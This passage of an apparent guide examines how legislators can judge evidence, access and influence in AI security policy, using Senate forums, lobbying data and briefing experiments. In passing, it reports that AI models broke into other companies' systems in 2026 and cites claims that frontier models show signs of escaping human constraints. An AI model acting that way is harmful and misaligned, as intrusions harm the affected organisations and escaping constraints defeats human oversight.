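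That doesn't mean the claim was a good basis for policy at the time. RTÉ's *Scientists call on EU Commission President to withdraw AI comment* notes that the scientists also asked von der Leyen to seek impartial scientific evidence, and this request remains reasonable whatever happened in 2026. She was arguing for a budget that could respond quickly to new technology, which required only a reasonable chance of rapid progress. A law that took effect when AI reached human reasoning would have required a much more certain forecast.

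### Speeches as signals of intent

Policymakers also read speeches to learn what a government believes and what it will do. Even a wrong forecast can be useful for this, because the government may act on it. Readers need to distinguish statements of evidence (what has happened), forecast (what may happen) and policy (what the government wants or will do).

On 30 November 2026 Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, gave a speech that his office published as *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). The same month Qiushi, the theory journal of China's Communist Party, published the essay *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* (2026). The table sorts the main statements from the speech and the essay.

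| Source | Statement | Kind | How to check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burnham | AI may be near a tipping point where it improves itself without human direction | Forecast | Compare it with measurements of how far AI speeds up AI research |
| Burnham | Humans must always keep control of AI | Policy | See whether a law or treaty comes to require it |
| Burnham | Britain will seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI as president of the G20 in 2027 | Policy | Follow the drafts and see who signs |
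| Burnham | He will chair a new Cabinet committee on AI | Policy | Ask how often it meets and what it decides |
| Qiushi | Frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints | Evidence | Read OpenAI's and Anthropic's accounts of the 2026 incidents |
| Qiushi | An intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI, could threaten human survival | Forecast | Ask for the reasoning, and who disputes it |

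METR's November estimate lends some support to Burnham's forecast, since it suggests that AI was already speeding up research at Anthropic, but it doesn't show AI improving itself without people in charge. Someone who quoted Burnham as evidence that the tipping point had arrived would make the same kind of error as the people who wrote that the NSA had confirmed a breach.

The speech is a more meaningful signal when compared with what Burnham had said and done before. In the summer, Manthorpe judged in *Andy Burnham's AI Question* that AI was not a priority for him. According to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*, Burnham told the House of Commons in September that AI posed risks to national security but could also help to keep people safe, and he had by then given the AI safety minister a seat at the Cabinet table. Two months later, he was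 committing his own time to the subject by promising to chair a committee. That promise is modest, but it is better evidence of his intentions than a warning, which doesn't commit a prime minister to doing anything.

Burnham may also have been thinking of Britain's own interests. Britain's AI Security Institute lost access to Mythos under the American order in June, and the Financial Times reported in September that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from the institute. The compact would cover disclosure of risks and independent checks, which would both help a country that tests other countries' models. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that he also indicated that international principles should come before a British AI bill, which a parliamentary committee had asked for in September. For a company or campaigner planning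 for 2027, this delay probably matters more than the line in the sand.

The Qiushi essay requires more caution. Its one piece of evidence is easy to check without trusting the journal, since American companies published the incidents themselves, but it is harder to judge what the essay reveals about China's leaders. *Trump on superintelligence* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, called it the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet. Qiushi is unlikely to print a view that the leadership finds unacceptable. But the leaders may tolerate an argument without sharing it, or may want foreign readers to see it. Anyone who relies on a particular phrase should have a Chinese speaker check the original.

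China's economic planning agency gave a plainer sign of policy on 3 November. It said the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for AI systems from development to retirement, ifeng reported in *China fits AI with a 'safety valve'* (2026). Neither text shows that Beijing would accept foreign inspectors or slow its own developers. An American senator who argues that China will never restrain AI should still count both as evidence against her claim, and ask a China specialist how strong that evidence is.

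## Judging who had access and whose views were heard

A legislature can hear only true claims and still be badly informed if it didn't invite people who knew other important facts. To judge whether this has happened, an outsider needs to know who had access to legislators, whom they worked for and what they thought.

The Senate's AI Insight Forums are a good case to practise on. Chuck Schumer, then majority leader, and Senators Mike Rounds, Todd Young and Martin Heinrich held nine of them between September and December 2023. The sessions were closed, but the organisers published the guests' names and many of their written statements. More than 150 experts took part, according to the Senate AI Working Group's *Roadmap for AI policy in the United States Senate*.

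### Counting the guests at the Senate's forums

Guests are easiest to count by employer. The table compares the opening forum on 13 September, which had 22 guests, with the national security forum on 6 December, which had 21. *US Senate AI ‘Insight Forum’ Tracker* (Miller, 2023) lists everyone at the security forum. Most of the names for the opening forum appear on *Topics and Issues*, a page from the trade association CDIA, and on the blog ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2023).

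| Main employer at the time | Opening forum | Security forum |
|---|---|---|
| Companies, investors and consultancies | 10 | 10 |
| None, but formerly head of a technology company | 2 | 1 |
| Trade associations | 2 | 1 |
| Think tanks, universities and AI non-profits | 3 | 3 |
| None, but formerly an official, officer or senator | 0 | 3 |
| Civil rights and civil liberties groups | 2 | 2 |
| Unions | 3 | 1 |

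If the top three rows are counted as industry, it had 14 of 22 seats (64 per cent) at the opening forum and 12 of 21 (57 per cent) at the security forum. Yet Miller calls the security forum perhaps the least balanced of the nine. Some of the difference between the count and his judgement comes from how people are classified. Michèle Flournoy, for example, ran a consultancy and also chaired a think tank, and Eric Schmidt, formerly of Google, chaired a policy project of his own. Anyone who publishes a count like this should say how they classified such people.

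But the main reason is that employers are only a rough guide to views, and views can be counted only on a specific question. At the opening forum, Schumer asked whether the government should play a role in regulating AI, and every guest raised a hand. They disagreed, though, about whether Congress should create a new agency or rely on existing ones. The security forum dealt largely with how fast the armed forces should adopt AI. By Miller's account, only three guests pressed for tighter limits or stricter oversight: Patrick Toomey of the American Civil Liberties Union, Faiza Patel of the Brennan Center for Justice, and Matthew Biggs, who led an engineers' union. Eight others worked for companies that sell to the armed forces. The table counts the retired officers and officials as outside industry, but they did little to balance the company guests.

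Sorting guests by employer can also hide disagreement. The 17 guests at the eighth forum, on "doomsday scenarios", included Jared Kaplan of Anthropic, Aleksander Mądry of OpenAI, and Andrew Ng and Martin Casado, who invest in AI companies. All four would count as industry, but Kaplan and Mądry worked for developers that publicly took catastrophic risk seriously, while Ng and Casado are well known for thinking such fears are exaggerated.

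Schumer asked everyone there for their "p(doom)", the probability they gave to an AI catastrophe. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told Miller that several people answered zero and that they coincided "almost perfectly" with those who had a financial interest. Russell was not a neutral observer, because he had signed a call to pause AI development. But a senator in the room could have checked his remark against the guest list.

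The Senate held a varied debate about the worst AI security risks, but hardly any senators heard it. More than 65 senators came to the opening forum, where Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and Sam Altman spoke. Apart from the four hosts, five senators attended part of the security forum and only two attended part of the forum on catastrophic risk.

Guests also get unequal speaking time, which a guest list doesn't show. At the security forum, Schumer put his first few questions to Schmidt. At the fourth forum, on high-impact uses of AI, sixteen guests shared two hours, or seven and a half minutes each if no senator spoke. Several people told Miller that the head of Clearview AI, a facial recognition company, got a notable share of that time. Dominique Harrison of the Joint Center for Political and Economic Studies said there wasn't time for her to raise her hand again.

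### The argument about closed doors

Fortune (2023) reported a backlash against the guest list and the closed format before the first forum met. Elizabeth Warren, who attended, called closed sessions for technology giants a "terrible precedent" for making laws and asked why the press had to stay outside. The objection is that executives who want to shape a law should make their case in public, where others can respond and later cite what they said.

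Schumer answered that ordinary committee hearings were not enough for a subject moving this fast. Some senators thought the forums had worked. Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, had expected a "nothingburger" but said "I learned a lot". Schumer said at the end of the series that its hosts had learned a great deal.

Both may well have learned from the private sessions, but neither showed that they had learned more than they would have in public. Senators were not allowed to ask questions at the opening forum, so privacy could not have made them more willing to ask elementary ones. The case for privacy is stronger for the later sessions, because guests at the fourth forum found that they could speak more freely than at a hearing.

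Todd Young said he was "frankly a little surprised" by how little the guests had disagreed about the government's role, and he found this encouraging. The lack of disagreement could equally mean that the questions were too general to divide anyone, or that the people who would have disagreed weren't there. The hosts published the names and statements, so outsiders can look into this, which they can't do for most closed briefings.

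### Why an interested adviser's advice is vague

A balanced guest list matters even if no guest tells an outright lie. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models an adviser who knows the facts and a decision-maker who doesn't, whose aims are known to differ. *Cheap Talk* (Wolitzky, 2024), a set of MIT lecture slides, works through the standard example.

Suppose the danger from a new AI model is a number d between 0 (harmless) and 1 (catastrophic), and all values are equally likely before anyone gives advice. A legislator chooses how strict to make a rule, a, on the same scale. She wants the rule to match the danger, so her loss is (a − d)². A campaigner knows d but wants a rule stricter than her ideal by a fixed amount b, his bias, so his loss is (a − d − b)². What he tells her affects his loss only through the rule she chooses, and she cannot check whether it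 is true.

The campaigner cannot credibly tell her the exact danger, because she knows that if she believed his figures, he would add b to the true one. But he can credibly place the danger in a broad band, such as "low" or "high", and she then sets the rule at the middle of that band. This works only if he is equally content with either band's rule when the danger is exactly on the border between two bands. Otherwise he would misreport when the danger was close to the border. With these losses, each band must therefore be 4b longer than the one below it.

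If the lowest band has length x and there are N bands, their lengths add up to Nx + 2N(N − 1)b. This sum must equal 1, because the bands cover the whole scale. Since x has to be greater than zero, the campaigner can send N distinct credible messages only if

2N(N − 1)b < 1.

With a bias of 0.05, three messages give 0.6, which is allowed, and four give 1.2, which is not. The campaigner can therefore say "low" (from 0 to about 0.13), "medium" (up to about 0.47) or "high" (above that). This crude advice removes about four fifths of the loss the legislator would expect without it. With a bias of 0.25, even two messages give exactly 1, which is not less than 1. That leaves only one message, so she learns nothing from him and sets the rule at 0.5 whatever he says. The campaigner loses too, because she ignores him even when the danger is real.

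The bands also differ in width. The campaigner's "low" is quite precise, but his "high" covers more than half the scale. The reverse is true of a company that wants laxer rules, whose reassurances are vague and whose admissions of serious danger are precise. A legislator should therefore usually learn more from an adviser who says something against his own interest. But she has to know whether his interest favors stricter or laxer rules, and people disagree about that for companies that sell both AI and protection from it.

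Nobody can measure the bias of a real company, so a senator can't use the formula to work out how many of Anthropic's statements to believe. The model also leaves out reputation, which gives an adviser who expects to advise again a reason to be accurate. And it assumes the legislator can't check what she is told. If she can get a company's logs or send in an outside evaluator, she is no longer limited to vague messages.

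### When a second adviser helps

Suppose the legislator also hears from a company that knows d and wants a laxer rule than she does. The campaigner has no reason to understate the danger and the company has no reason to overstate it, so if both give her the same figure, she can be fairly confident of it. If either distorts the figure, the other benefits from exposing the distortion.

Wolitzky describes how two advisers can, in theory, be led to reveal everything. The legislator follows their advice when they agree and picks an extreme rule that both would hate when they contradict each other, so neither wants to cause a contradiction. This works only if the range of possible rules is wide compared with the advisers' biases. A real legislator would not pass an extreme law to punish two witnesses for disagreeing, but she can make each of them answer the other's evidence in front of her, and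 the one who can't will lose credibility.

A second adviser helps a legislature much less if he has the same bias as the first, because two campaigners can both call the risk high without helping legislators judge how high it is. He also helps less if he doesn't know the facts. No critic of OpenAI knew them in the days after the Hugging Face breach. Giving an evaluator like METR access to a developer's records may therefore help a legislature more than finding another critic.

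Rival companies may also give the same advice. OpenAI and Anthropic compete, but both would like the government to buy advanced AI, so a committee that heard from only these two would hear one side on that question.

### What gets people a meeting

Political donations seem to help people reach the most senior people in Congress. Kalla and Broockman's *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials* reports a field experiment, a study that randomly varies what real policymakers receive and compares what they then do. In the summer of 2013, CREDO Action, a liberal campaign group, emailed 191 House offices to ask for meetings about a bill to ban a chemical. Everyone who would attend was a local member of the group who had given to political campaigns. The emails described them as "active political donors" to a randomly chosen third of the offices and as "concerned constituents"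 to the rest.

When the email mentioned donations, 12.5 per cent of offices offered a meeting with the member of Congress or the chief of staff, compared with 2.4 per cent when it did not. Donors were no more likely than constituents to be offered a meeting of any kind (about 52 per cent against 57 per cent). For a briefing on a technical subject, the seniority of the listener may matter a good deal.

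The percentages represent small numbers of offices, roughly eight out of 64 compared with three out of 127. All the representatives belonged to one party and heard from one group about one bill. The experiment also provides little evidence on whether access changes policy, because only nine of the legislators later co-sponsored the bill, the same share in each experimental condition.

Jenkins, Landgrave and Martinez used a different kind of test in *Do political donors have greater access to government officials?* They studied how municipalities in five American states handled requests for public records, and found no evidence that donors had better access. This is compatible with the earlier result, because a town has a legal duty to answer a records request, whereas a member of Congress can choose whom to meet.

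Legislators need electoral support and information about policy, and they favour people who can supply either, according to *Campaign Contributions and Access to Congressional Offices*, a study of foreign lobbying. AI developers can supply both. In Axios' *How AI swallowed tech lobbying in 2025* (2026), a trade association's lobbyist said that demand for education about AI had "shot through the roof".

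Companies pay for many of these contacts. Meta spent $26.29 million on federal lobbying in 2025 and employed 89 lobbyists, about one for every six members of Congress, according to Issue One's *Armies of Lobbyists Helped Big Tech Rack up Victories*. The same analysis gives $16.62 million for Alphabet, Google's parent company, and $2.99 million for OpenAI. *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying* puts Alphabet at $13.10 million, so anyone who quotes such a figure should name its source. Anthropic spent $3.1 million, more than four times as much as the year before, according to Bloomberg Government's *Lobbying Spending Splurge Rockets Trump-Linked Firm to the Top*.

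Lobbying totals cover every subject a company lobbies on, and Meta also has social networks to defend, so its larger total does not mean that it had more to say about AI security risk. The developers have been catching up. OpenAI, Anthropic and the chipmaker Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million in the third quarter of 2026, 61 per cent more than a year earlier, according to POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026). Gold (2026) reports in *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* that Meta alone spent $5.9 million that quarter.

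Lobbying totals leave out election spending, which is larger still. Anthropic gave $40 million to Public First Action, a political fund that supports candidates who favour AI regulation, according to *Anthropic splashes out $40M in fight over AI regulations in Congress* (Earle, 2026). That is about thirteen times its 2025 lobbying budget. Leading the Future, a fund linked to OpenAI, is on the other side.

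Spending is also a poor measure of how many legislators someone has reached, as ControlAI's small British team showed.

### Regulatory capture

In *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues say regulatory capture requires both a policy that goes against the public interest and industry influence that brought it about. Extensive access is therefore not enough to show capture. A company has not captured Congress if it persuades members to pass a good law, or if it lobbies for a bad law and fails.

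Researchers held 17 interviews with policy experts in January and February 2024, mostly in the United States, and showed each expert a list of ways industry might influence policy. Setting the agenda came up in 15 interviews, direct advocacy (such as private meetings and dinners) in 13, influence through academics in 10, and control of information in 9. Only one expert mentioned flooding officials with more material than they could assess, which fits the later finding that companies' comments to agencies cite few sources.

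Most of the experts did not think American AI policy was already captured by industry. They worried mainly that industry would bring about weak rules or none. Only three discussed companies using regulation against competitors, and one of them said regulatory barriers to entry hardly mattered because training a model already cost a billion dollars.

These numbers reflect what informed people had noticed and don't measure how strong each kind of influence was. Wei and colleagues left out anyone then working for a company that develops general-purpose models, so no current employee could give the accused companies' side. The experts also named 14 different goals for AI regulation, and people with different ideas of the public interest will disagree about which laws go against it.

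*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) later covered more cases. It listed 27 patterns of capture and found 249 instances in 100 news articles about the EU's AI Act and three of the AI summits. Narratives such as "regulation stifles innovation" were among the most common. The catalogue of tactics is useful, but an argument in a newspaper meets only part of Wei and colleagues' definition. Some regulation does stifle innovation, so a company that says so may be right as well as self-interested.

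*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that technology firms have often exploited existing rules instead of seeking new ones to keep rivals out. It also argues that an AI regulator could come under pressure from lawyers, universities, health care and other professions that AI threatens. A legislator who checks only for the influence of AI companies would overlook these groups.

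### Playing risk down and playing it up

The AI industry faces two opposite accusations, one of which is that companies play down the danger to avoid rules. Experts interviewed by Wei and colleagues described companies telling policymakers that regulation would make America lose an arms race with China. Wei and colleagues also note that companies that support regulation in public are often much less supportive in private. Axios contrasts OpenAI's efforts to avoid broad regulation with Altman's support for it a few years earlier.

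The other charge is that safety-minded companies play up the danger so that Congress will pass rules their smaller rivals cannot afford to follow. Earle reports that some members of Congress suspect Anthropic of this. James Andrew Lewis, a former American diplomat, told him, "You get a benefit from regulation because it hinders your competitors." *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) raises a more general worry, that lawmakers in a hurry to deal with a perceived threat turn to those who understand it, often the dominant companies.

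Campaigners have a similar conflict of interest, though they have no product to protect. Alarm brings them attention, donations and members, and a group founded to prevent human extinction would find it awkward to report that the risk had fallen.

Both charges concern motives, and neither settles how dangerous AI is. The break-ins of 2026 happened regardless of what Anthropic hoped to gain from stricter rules. The charges are also hard to disprove, because a critic can read almost any statement as either complacency or scaremongering. Examining the text of a proposed rule is more productive. The charge that a company is trying to exclude competitors looks weak if it asks for a duty that would fall on its own strongest models and exempt small developers, and much stronger if it asks for a licence that it could get easily but a university laboratory couldn't.

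Brendan Steinhauser, who heads a non-profit that wants more AI oversight, told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation", but Anthropic's $40 million shows that this is an exaggeration. Legislators benefit when rich companies want different laws, because each company has a reason to find the flaws in the other's proposal, but the companies are less likely to point out flaws that suit them both.

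### Views that often go missing

Legislators discussing catastrophe seldom hear from people who expect AI to change a great deal but doubt that it will lead to superintelligence. Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist who takes roughly this position, attended the Senate's fourth forum, where he argued that some AI products, such as tools that screen job candidates by video, may not work at all. He was not at the eighth forum, where his view would have complicated a debate between people who gave high odds of doom and people who gave low odds. Senators heard nobody with a similar view at the September 2026 hearing either.

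The people who protect small organisations were also missing. The guests at the security forum came from companies such as Palantir and Microsoft, and none ran the computers of a small hospital, a town or a water utility. At the 2026 hearing, Kurt Gaudette of Dragos described the problems of small utilities well, but he works for a company that sells protection. Hugging Face itself had no witness there. Small developers are in a similar position, since a reporting duty that takes an OpenAI lawyer a few hours could take up much of a ten-person company's week.

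Of the 127 guests at the first seven Senate forums, 13 came from unions. Union representatives usually talk mainly about jobs, a separate problem from AI security risk, but they also see things that executives don't. At the security forum, Biggs argued that people should take part in every decision about national and homeland security. Biggs also argued that agencies should keep their core skills in-house instead of handing the work to contractors, which the contractors in the room had no reason to suggest.

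### What records of meetings show

Counting is possible only if somebody publishes who met whom. The American, British and European rules each leave different gaps.

| Place | What the public can see | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Each quarter, how much an organisation spent on lobbying, its lobbyists' names, the subjects, and the chambers and agencies they contacted | Which member or aide they met, on what date, and what they said; visits by executives who do not lobby enough to register |
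| United Kingdom | Lists, usually quarterly, of the outside organisations that ministers and the most senior officials met, with a few words on the purpose | Meetings with other MPs, peers and most officials; companies' in-house lobbyists, who need not register |
| European Union | Meetings that commissioners, their advisers and the Commission's managers hold with lobbyists, and members of the European Parliament's scheduled meetings | Informal contacts; most lobbying of national governments, which also vote on EU laws; most of what anyone said |

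Anthropic reported nearly $2 million of lobbying for the second quarter of 2026, on subjects including export controls, cybersecurity and AI safety standards. Its lobbyists met lawmakers in both chambers and officials at the White House and the Commerce Department, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026). In the same quarter, Anthropic showed Mythos to the House Homeland Security Committee. A form that lists only "House of Representatives" doesn't reveal this, and journalists found out because members talked about it.

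American law requires much more disclosure from people who lobby for foreign governments than from those who lobby for domestic companies. Foreign governments' lobbyists have to report individual contacts, which is why researchers who study access to Congress sometimes use foreign lobbying records. Congress could require the same of domestic companies. Canada's register, which lists ControlAI's meetings there, already comes close to this standard.

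The European records make it possible to count meetings. Wei and colleagues cite a figure that 77 per cent of the meetings on AI registered by high-level members of the European Commission in 2023 were with industry. lgonza used the British lists to count ministers' meetings with industry. Those lists would not show ControlAI's meetings with backbenchers, so anyone who relied on them would think the campaign had hardly any access.

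No register in the table records what people learned. A meeting about "AI opportunities" could have been an hour-long discussion of model theft or just a chance to be photographed with a chief executive. Stricter rules can also push conversations into dinners and phone calls that nobody writes down. About a month after each closed briefing, committees could publish its date, the speakers and their employers, the number of members present and any document that isn't confidential. This would be a modest improvement and would not expose any secrets.

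### Why equal time is not accuracy

A legislature that kept a perfect record of whom it heard from could still go wrong by giving every view the same weight. Suppose the true danger on the model's scale is 0.2, but a company says 0.1 and a campaigner says 0.9. A legislator who averages the two gets 0.5, which is much further from the truth than the company's figure. If the campaigner had said 0.5, the average would have been 0.3. Averaging therefore rewards whoever exaggerates more, and advisers who expect it will exaggerate.

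How much time a view deserves depends on the kind of question. While nobody knew who had broken into Hugging Face, it made sense to hear several theories. Once OpenAI had admitted its part, it would have been misleading for a panel to give equal time to the theory that a foreign spy agency was responsible. On factual questions like this one, a panel should hear from the people with the best evidence, even if they all agree.

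No evidence settles whether AI systems will one day permanently escape human control, and well-informed people give very different odds. A legislator needs to hear the range of views and, above all, the reasons for them, because the number of panellists on each side mostly reflects whom the organiser invited. She should be suspicious if a panel is unanimous on this question, though not if it is unanimous about what the logs contain.

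How much risk to accept is partly a question of values. A nurse whose hospital might lose its computers for a week has as good a claim to be heard on that question as a computer scientist, though she may have nothing to add about how the attack would work. A committee chair choosing five witnesses for a hearing on the next break-in could invite two people who have read the logs, an expert who disputes their interpretation, someone who defends a small hospital or utility against attacks, and someone who would have to pay for the proposed rule.

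## Judging whether briefings changed minds or policy

A committee chair who picks five good witnesses still doesn't know whether the committee learned anything from them. Briefers usually count meetings and signatures because those are easy to count, and policymakers usually say a session was useful out of politeness. If a bill follows, everyone who spoke to its sponsor has a reason to claim some credit.

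A briefing can win attention, add knowledge, change a position or change the law, and each of these calls for its own evidence.

| Outcome | Good evidence | Weak evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | She makes time for a meeting, asks a follow-up question or gets the subject onto a committee's agenda | Somebody sent her an email or an invitation |
| Knowledge | Weeks later, she or her aide can correctly explain something they got wrong before | She praises the briefing or repeats a phrase from it |
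| Position | She votes, cosponsors or speaks differently from before, and similar colleagues who had no briefing do not | She signs a statement she may have agreed with already |
| Law | Dated drafts show a clause changing after the briefing, and the drafter confirms why | A bill on the same subject appears |

It is hard to tell what would have happened without a briefing, since policymakers also read the news and talk to each other. Field experiments address this by randomly choosing who receives the information, so the groups are otherwise alike on average.

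### Emails about AI to state legislators

In *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-Setting*, Schiff and Schiff (2023) tested what draws attention to AI policy. In late 2021 they worked with an AI think tank to email more than 7,300 US state legislative offices. Some offices got a story, such as Robert Williams's wrongful arrest because of facial recognition. Others got expert information with a fact sheet. A control group got only a description of the think tank and a link to its website. Each kind of email came in two versions, one about technological competition and one about ethics, and all included an invitation to a webinar.

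The researchers counted an office as engaged if anyone there clicked on the story or fact sheet, clicked to register for the webinar, or attended it. Engagement was 34 per cent higher with stories than in the control group, and 28 per cent higher with expert information. Schiff and Schiff conclude that stories worked as well as expertise and the ethical version worked as well as the economic one.

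These are relative increases, and neither the study's abstract nor Schiff and Schiff's summary for general readers gives the absolute rates. A 34 per cent increase could mean that about 4 in 100 offices engaged, compared with 3 in 100 in the control group, or about 40 compared with 30. The lower figures seem more likely because only about 2 per cent of legislators answered a survey on AI that the same researchers emailed that December, though a click takes less effort than a survey.

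A click is also weak evidence of knowledge. An aide may open a fact sheet, read two lines and close it, and the legislator may never hear of it. Some clicks may come from security software that checks links automatically, although random assignment should have spread those evenly across the groups. The experiment didn't measure what anyone remembered or believed afterwards, so it is evidence only about attention.

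A story that wins attention can even reduce support. In *When “Tried and True” Advocacy Strategies Backfire*, Winett, Niederdeppe and colleagues (2021) report that narrative messages can undermine state legislators' support for childcare policies. More clicks on a frightening story about AI don't necessarily mean that readers agree with the campaigner's remedy.

The experiment applies to AI security better than most experiments do because it concerned AI and real legislators. But it took place a year before ChatGPT, when the subject was new to most offices, and offices in states with less experience of AI policy engaged more. By 2026, few legislators still had to be told that AI mattered. Legislatures with more staff and resources also engaged more, so an email campaign may mostly reach offices that have less need for it.

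### Briefing legislators on bills

Adam Zelizer, a political scientist, went further and measured legislators' positions. He worked as an unpaid intern for the Veterans Caucus in a southern state legislature that he does not name. He prepared one-page reports on 16 bills about veterans and met 76 of the chamber's 99 members (*Legislating while Learning*, Zelizer 2018). He explained four of the bills, chosen at random, to each member he met. He could then compare what each legislator did about those four bills with what the same legislator did about the other twelve.

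Legislators cosponsored 13.5 per cent of the bills explained to them in briefings and 8.1 per cent of the others. That is about 16 extra cosponsorships from 76 briefings of about 15 minutes each. The true increase could plausibly be anywhere from 1 to 10 percentage points.

The briefings pointed out a drafting error in one of the bills. Legislators who had heard about the error were 17 points less likely to vote for the bill, even though its sponsor had corrected it by then. Zelizer is cautious about this result because it rests on a single bill that he singled out afterwards. He finds it reassuring that legislators responded to a flaw. It is also a little worrying that they seem to have kept acting on the criticism after it was out of date. An office that heard in August why Anthropic's models had broken into other companies' systems could have made the same mistake by still relying on that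 explanation in October.

Zelizer didn't test what the legislators knew, but he has indirect evidence that they learned something. The briefings had about the same effect on bills that reached the floor, which everyone would have heard about. The effect should have been smaller for those bills if the briefings had only made legislators aware that a bill existed.

Changing legislators' positions did not guarantee that a bill would become law. One of the bills would have stopped students in military training from losing part of a scholarship because of their extra classes. It failed because it would have cost money, although probably no legislator would have campaigned against it.

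Zelizer (2018), in *How Responsive Are Legislators to Policy Information?*, reports that the briefings won over legislators who were already inclined to support a bill but did little to persuade the rest, so the same accurate information widened the gap between the two groups. A campaigner who briefs people with a known interest in AI risk may get many signatures but leave the legislature more divided.

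### How information spreads between colleagues

Most legislators in that state shared an office suite with a colleague, and their assistants sat in the same room. Zelizer returned in 2016 to see whether a briefing also affected the colleague who hadn't had one, and found that it did. He first put this effect at nearly 80 per cent of the direct effect, then at about 60 per cent in an interview with Grossmann (2022), *Policymakers Follow Informed Expertise*. He based the lower figure on *Is Position-Taking Contagious?* (2019), which pools both experiments. The effect appeared for bills that reached the floor but not for those that died in committee, which suggests that legislators ask a colleague when they have to vote.

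The 2016 experiment also compared briefings by staff with briefings by advocates. According to Zelizer's (2018) *Supplementary Materials for “Is Position-Taking Contagious?”*, staff briefings raised cosponsorship by an estimated 4.4 percentage points and advocates' briefings by 0.7, after allowing for differences between bills and legislators. The margins of error are much larger than the gap between these estimates, so the results don't show that staff briefings work better or that advocates' briefings have no effect.

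Fong (2020), in *Expertise, Networks, and Influence in Congress*, studied members of Congress who joined a committee mid-session, when little else was changing. Colleagues who had often cosponsored their bills then voted with them about four more times per session on that committee's subjects. These colleagues had already agreed with them on 73 per cent of votes, so four more removed a fair part of the remaining disagreement. Fong couldn't assign committee seats at random, so this is weaker evidence than an experiment.

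Zelizer's finding that a briefing's influence spreads between colleagues probably applies to AI security better than the size of the effect he measured. He chose veterans' bills because hardly anyone opposed them, and none of the state's 579 registered lobbyists represented veterans. A senator deciding on an AI bill has heard from companies, campaigners and the White House, so 15 minutes with an intern would change much less. Members outside the relevant committees are more like Zelizer's legislators. They may never attend a briefing on AI and may follow a colleague who did, even if that colleague misunderstood it.

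### Brazilian mayors and reminder letters

For *How Research Affects Policy* (2021), the economists Jonas Hjort, Diana Moreira, Gautam Rao and Juan Francisco Santini measured what governments did in experiments with 2,150 Brazilian municipalities. In one experiment, mayors were willing to pay to learn the results of studies, valued larger studies more, and changed their beliefs after hearing the findings. In another, the researchers told some mayors about evidence that reminder letters get more people to pay their taxes. Those mayors' municipalities were 10 percentage points more likely to start sending such letters.

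This is the best evidence here that information alone can change policy, but the policy was unusually easy to change. Mayors could send the letters without asking a legislature, the letters cost little, and researchers had already shown that they worked. AI security has a few similar measures, such as changing default passwords on a water utility's equipment. An official who runs computer systems could act on a briefing about passwords, as the mayors did on theirs about letters. Nobody has run a trial of liability for AI developers or of a licensing regime, so a briefer can't offer a senator comparable evidence for either, and a senator can't enact either by herself.

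### When the parties have already taken sides

The effect of information may also depend on whether legislators already know which side they are on. In *How New Issues Become Polarized*, Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff surveyed 129 state legislators from 44 states in late 2021 and early 2022, and studied four AI laws that states passed between 2019 and 2022. Only about 2 per cent of the legislators they contacted answered, so those who did were probably more interested in AI than their colleagues. Republicans were somewhat overrepresented.

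The two parties broadly agreed about the problem. Sixty-five per cent of the legislators wanted to start regulating AI right away, with no clear difference between the parties, and 73 per cent called its social and ethical risks a major concern. They disagreed about remedies. Sixty-seven per cent of Democrats supported formal government regulation, compared with only 38 per cent of Republicans. Republicans were also about 31 percentage points less likely to support building the government's own AI expertise, so a proposal to hire people who could check a company's claims can also divide legislators by party.

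The wording of a bill could start or stop a partisan fight. In Idaho in 2019, a bill on software that helps judges decide whom to release before trial met resistance because it required proof that the software was free of racial bias. Its Republican sponsor dropped that requirement but kept one that the software's workings be open to the public, and the bill passed unanimously. In Illinois, a 2019 law requiring employers to tell applicants when AI would assess their video interviews passed with support from both parties, but some Republicans opposed a 2021 amendment that made employers report applicants' race.

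The survey came before ChatGPT and didn't ask about stolen models or loss of control, but it helps explain why the Senate could grow more alarmed in 2026 without getting closer to a law. A Republican who accepts that AI is dangerous but objects to a federal regulator has little use for another briefing on the danger. She needs to know what an audit would cost, which companies would have to undergo one, and whether it would have caught the Hugging Face breach. People who want to inform legislators about the risk should do so early, before a party leader or president has told members what to think.

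Who does the briefing also matters. Republicans in the survey put much more weight on hearing from private companies than Democrats did, but the two parties ranked academics about equally on security and economic competition.

Another of Zelizer's experiments suggests a way to reach legislators across party lines. A bipartisan caucus of first-term members discussed bills it had picked at random. Support rose most among members outside the sponsor's party, who usually backed the other party's bills less than their own views would predict. This is a reason to discuss AI with both parties in the same room, though these bills too were on subjects with broad support.

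### The Senate talks after an Anthropic researcher resigned

Without an experiment, an outsider has to reconstruct events from dates and drafts. People close to the talks on a Senate AI safety bill said the main impetus was the resignation of Jacob Coxon, the Anthropic researcher. The evidence that his resignation drew attention is stronger than the evidence that it had any other effect.

On 4 September 2026, Irwin reported that no committee seemed to be planning a hearing on the Hugging Face breach, although 20 representatives had asked for open hearings. Coxon resigned four days later. On 10 September, Gold wrote in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (2026) that the warning had "jolted awake" some lawmakers. But the news about the hijacked German website was only days old, the Senate was about to return from its summer recess, and AI companies soon called for a slowdown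 themselves. On 16 September, ARI (2026) published a letter from a coalition of campaign groups that cited both the summer's incidents and "multiple whistleblower accounts". Coxon may have got the credit partly because one person's resignation makes a better story than a series of incident reports.

The resignation is unlikely to have started the bill. Gold reported that AI companies and advocacy groups were already commenting on a draft by Senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune, the majority leader. Senate staff would hardly have negotiated, written and circulated a text within two days. The resignation may have made the three senators hurry, or made them more willing to talk about the bill.

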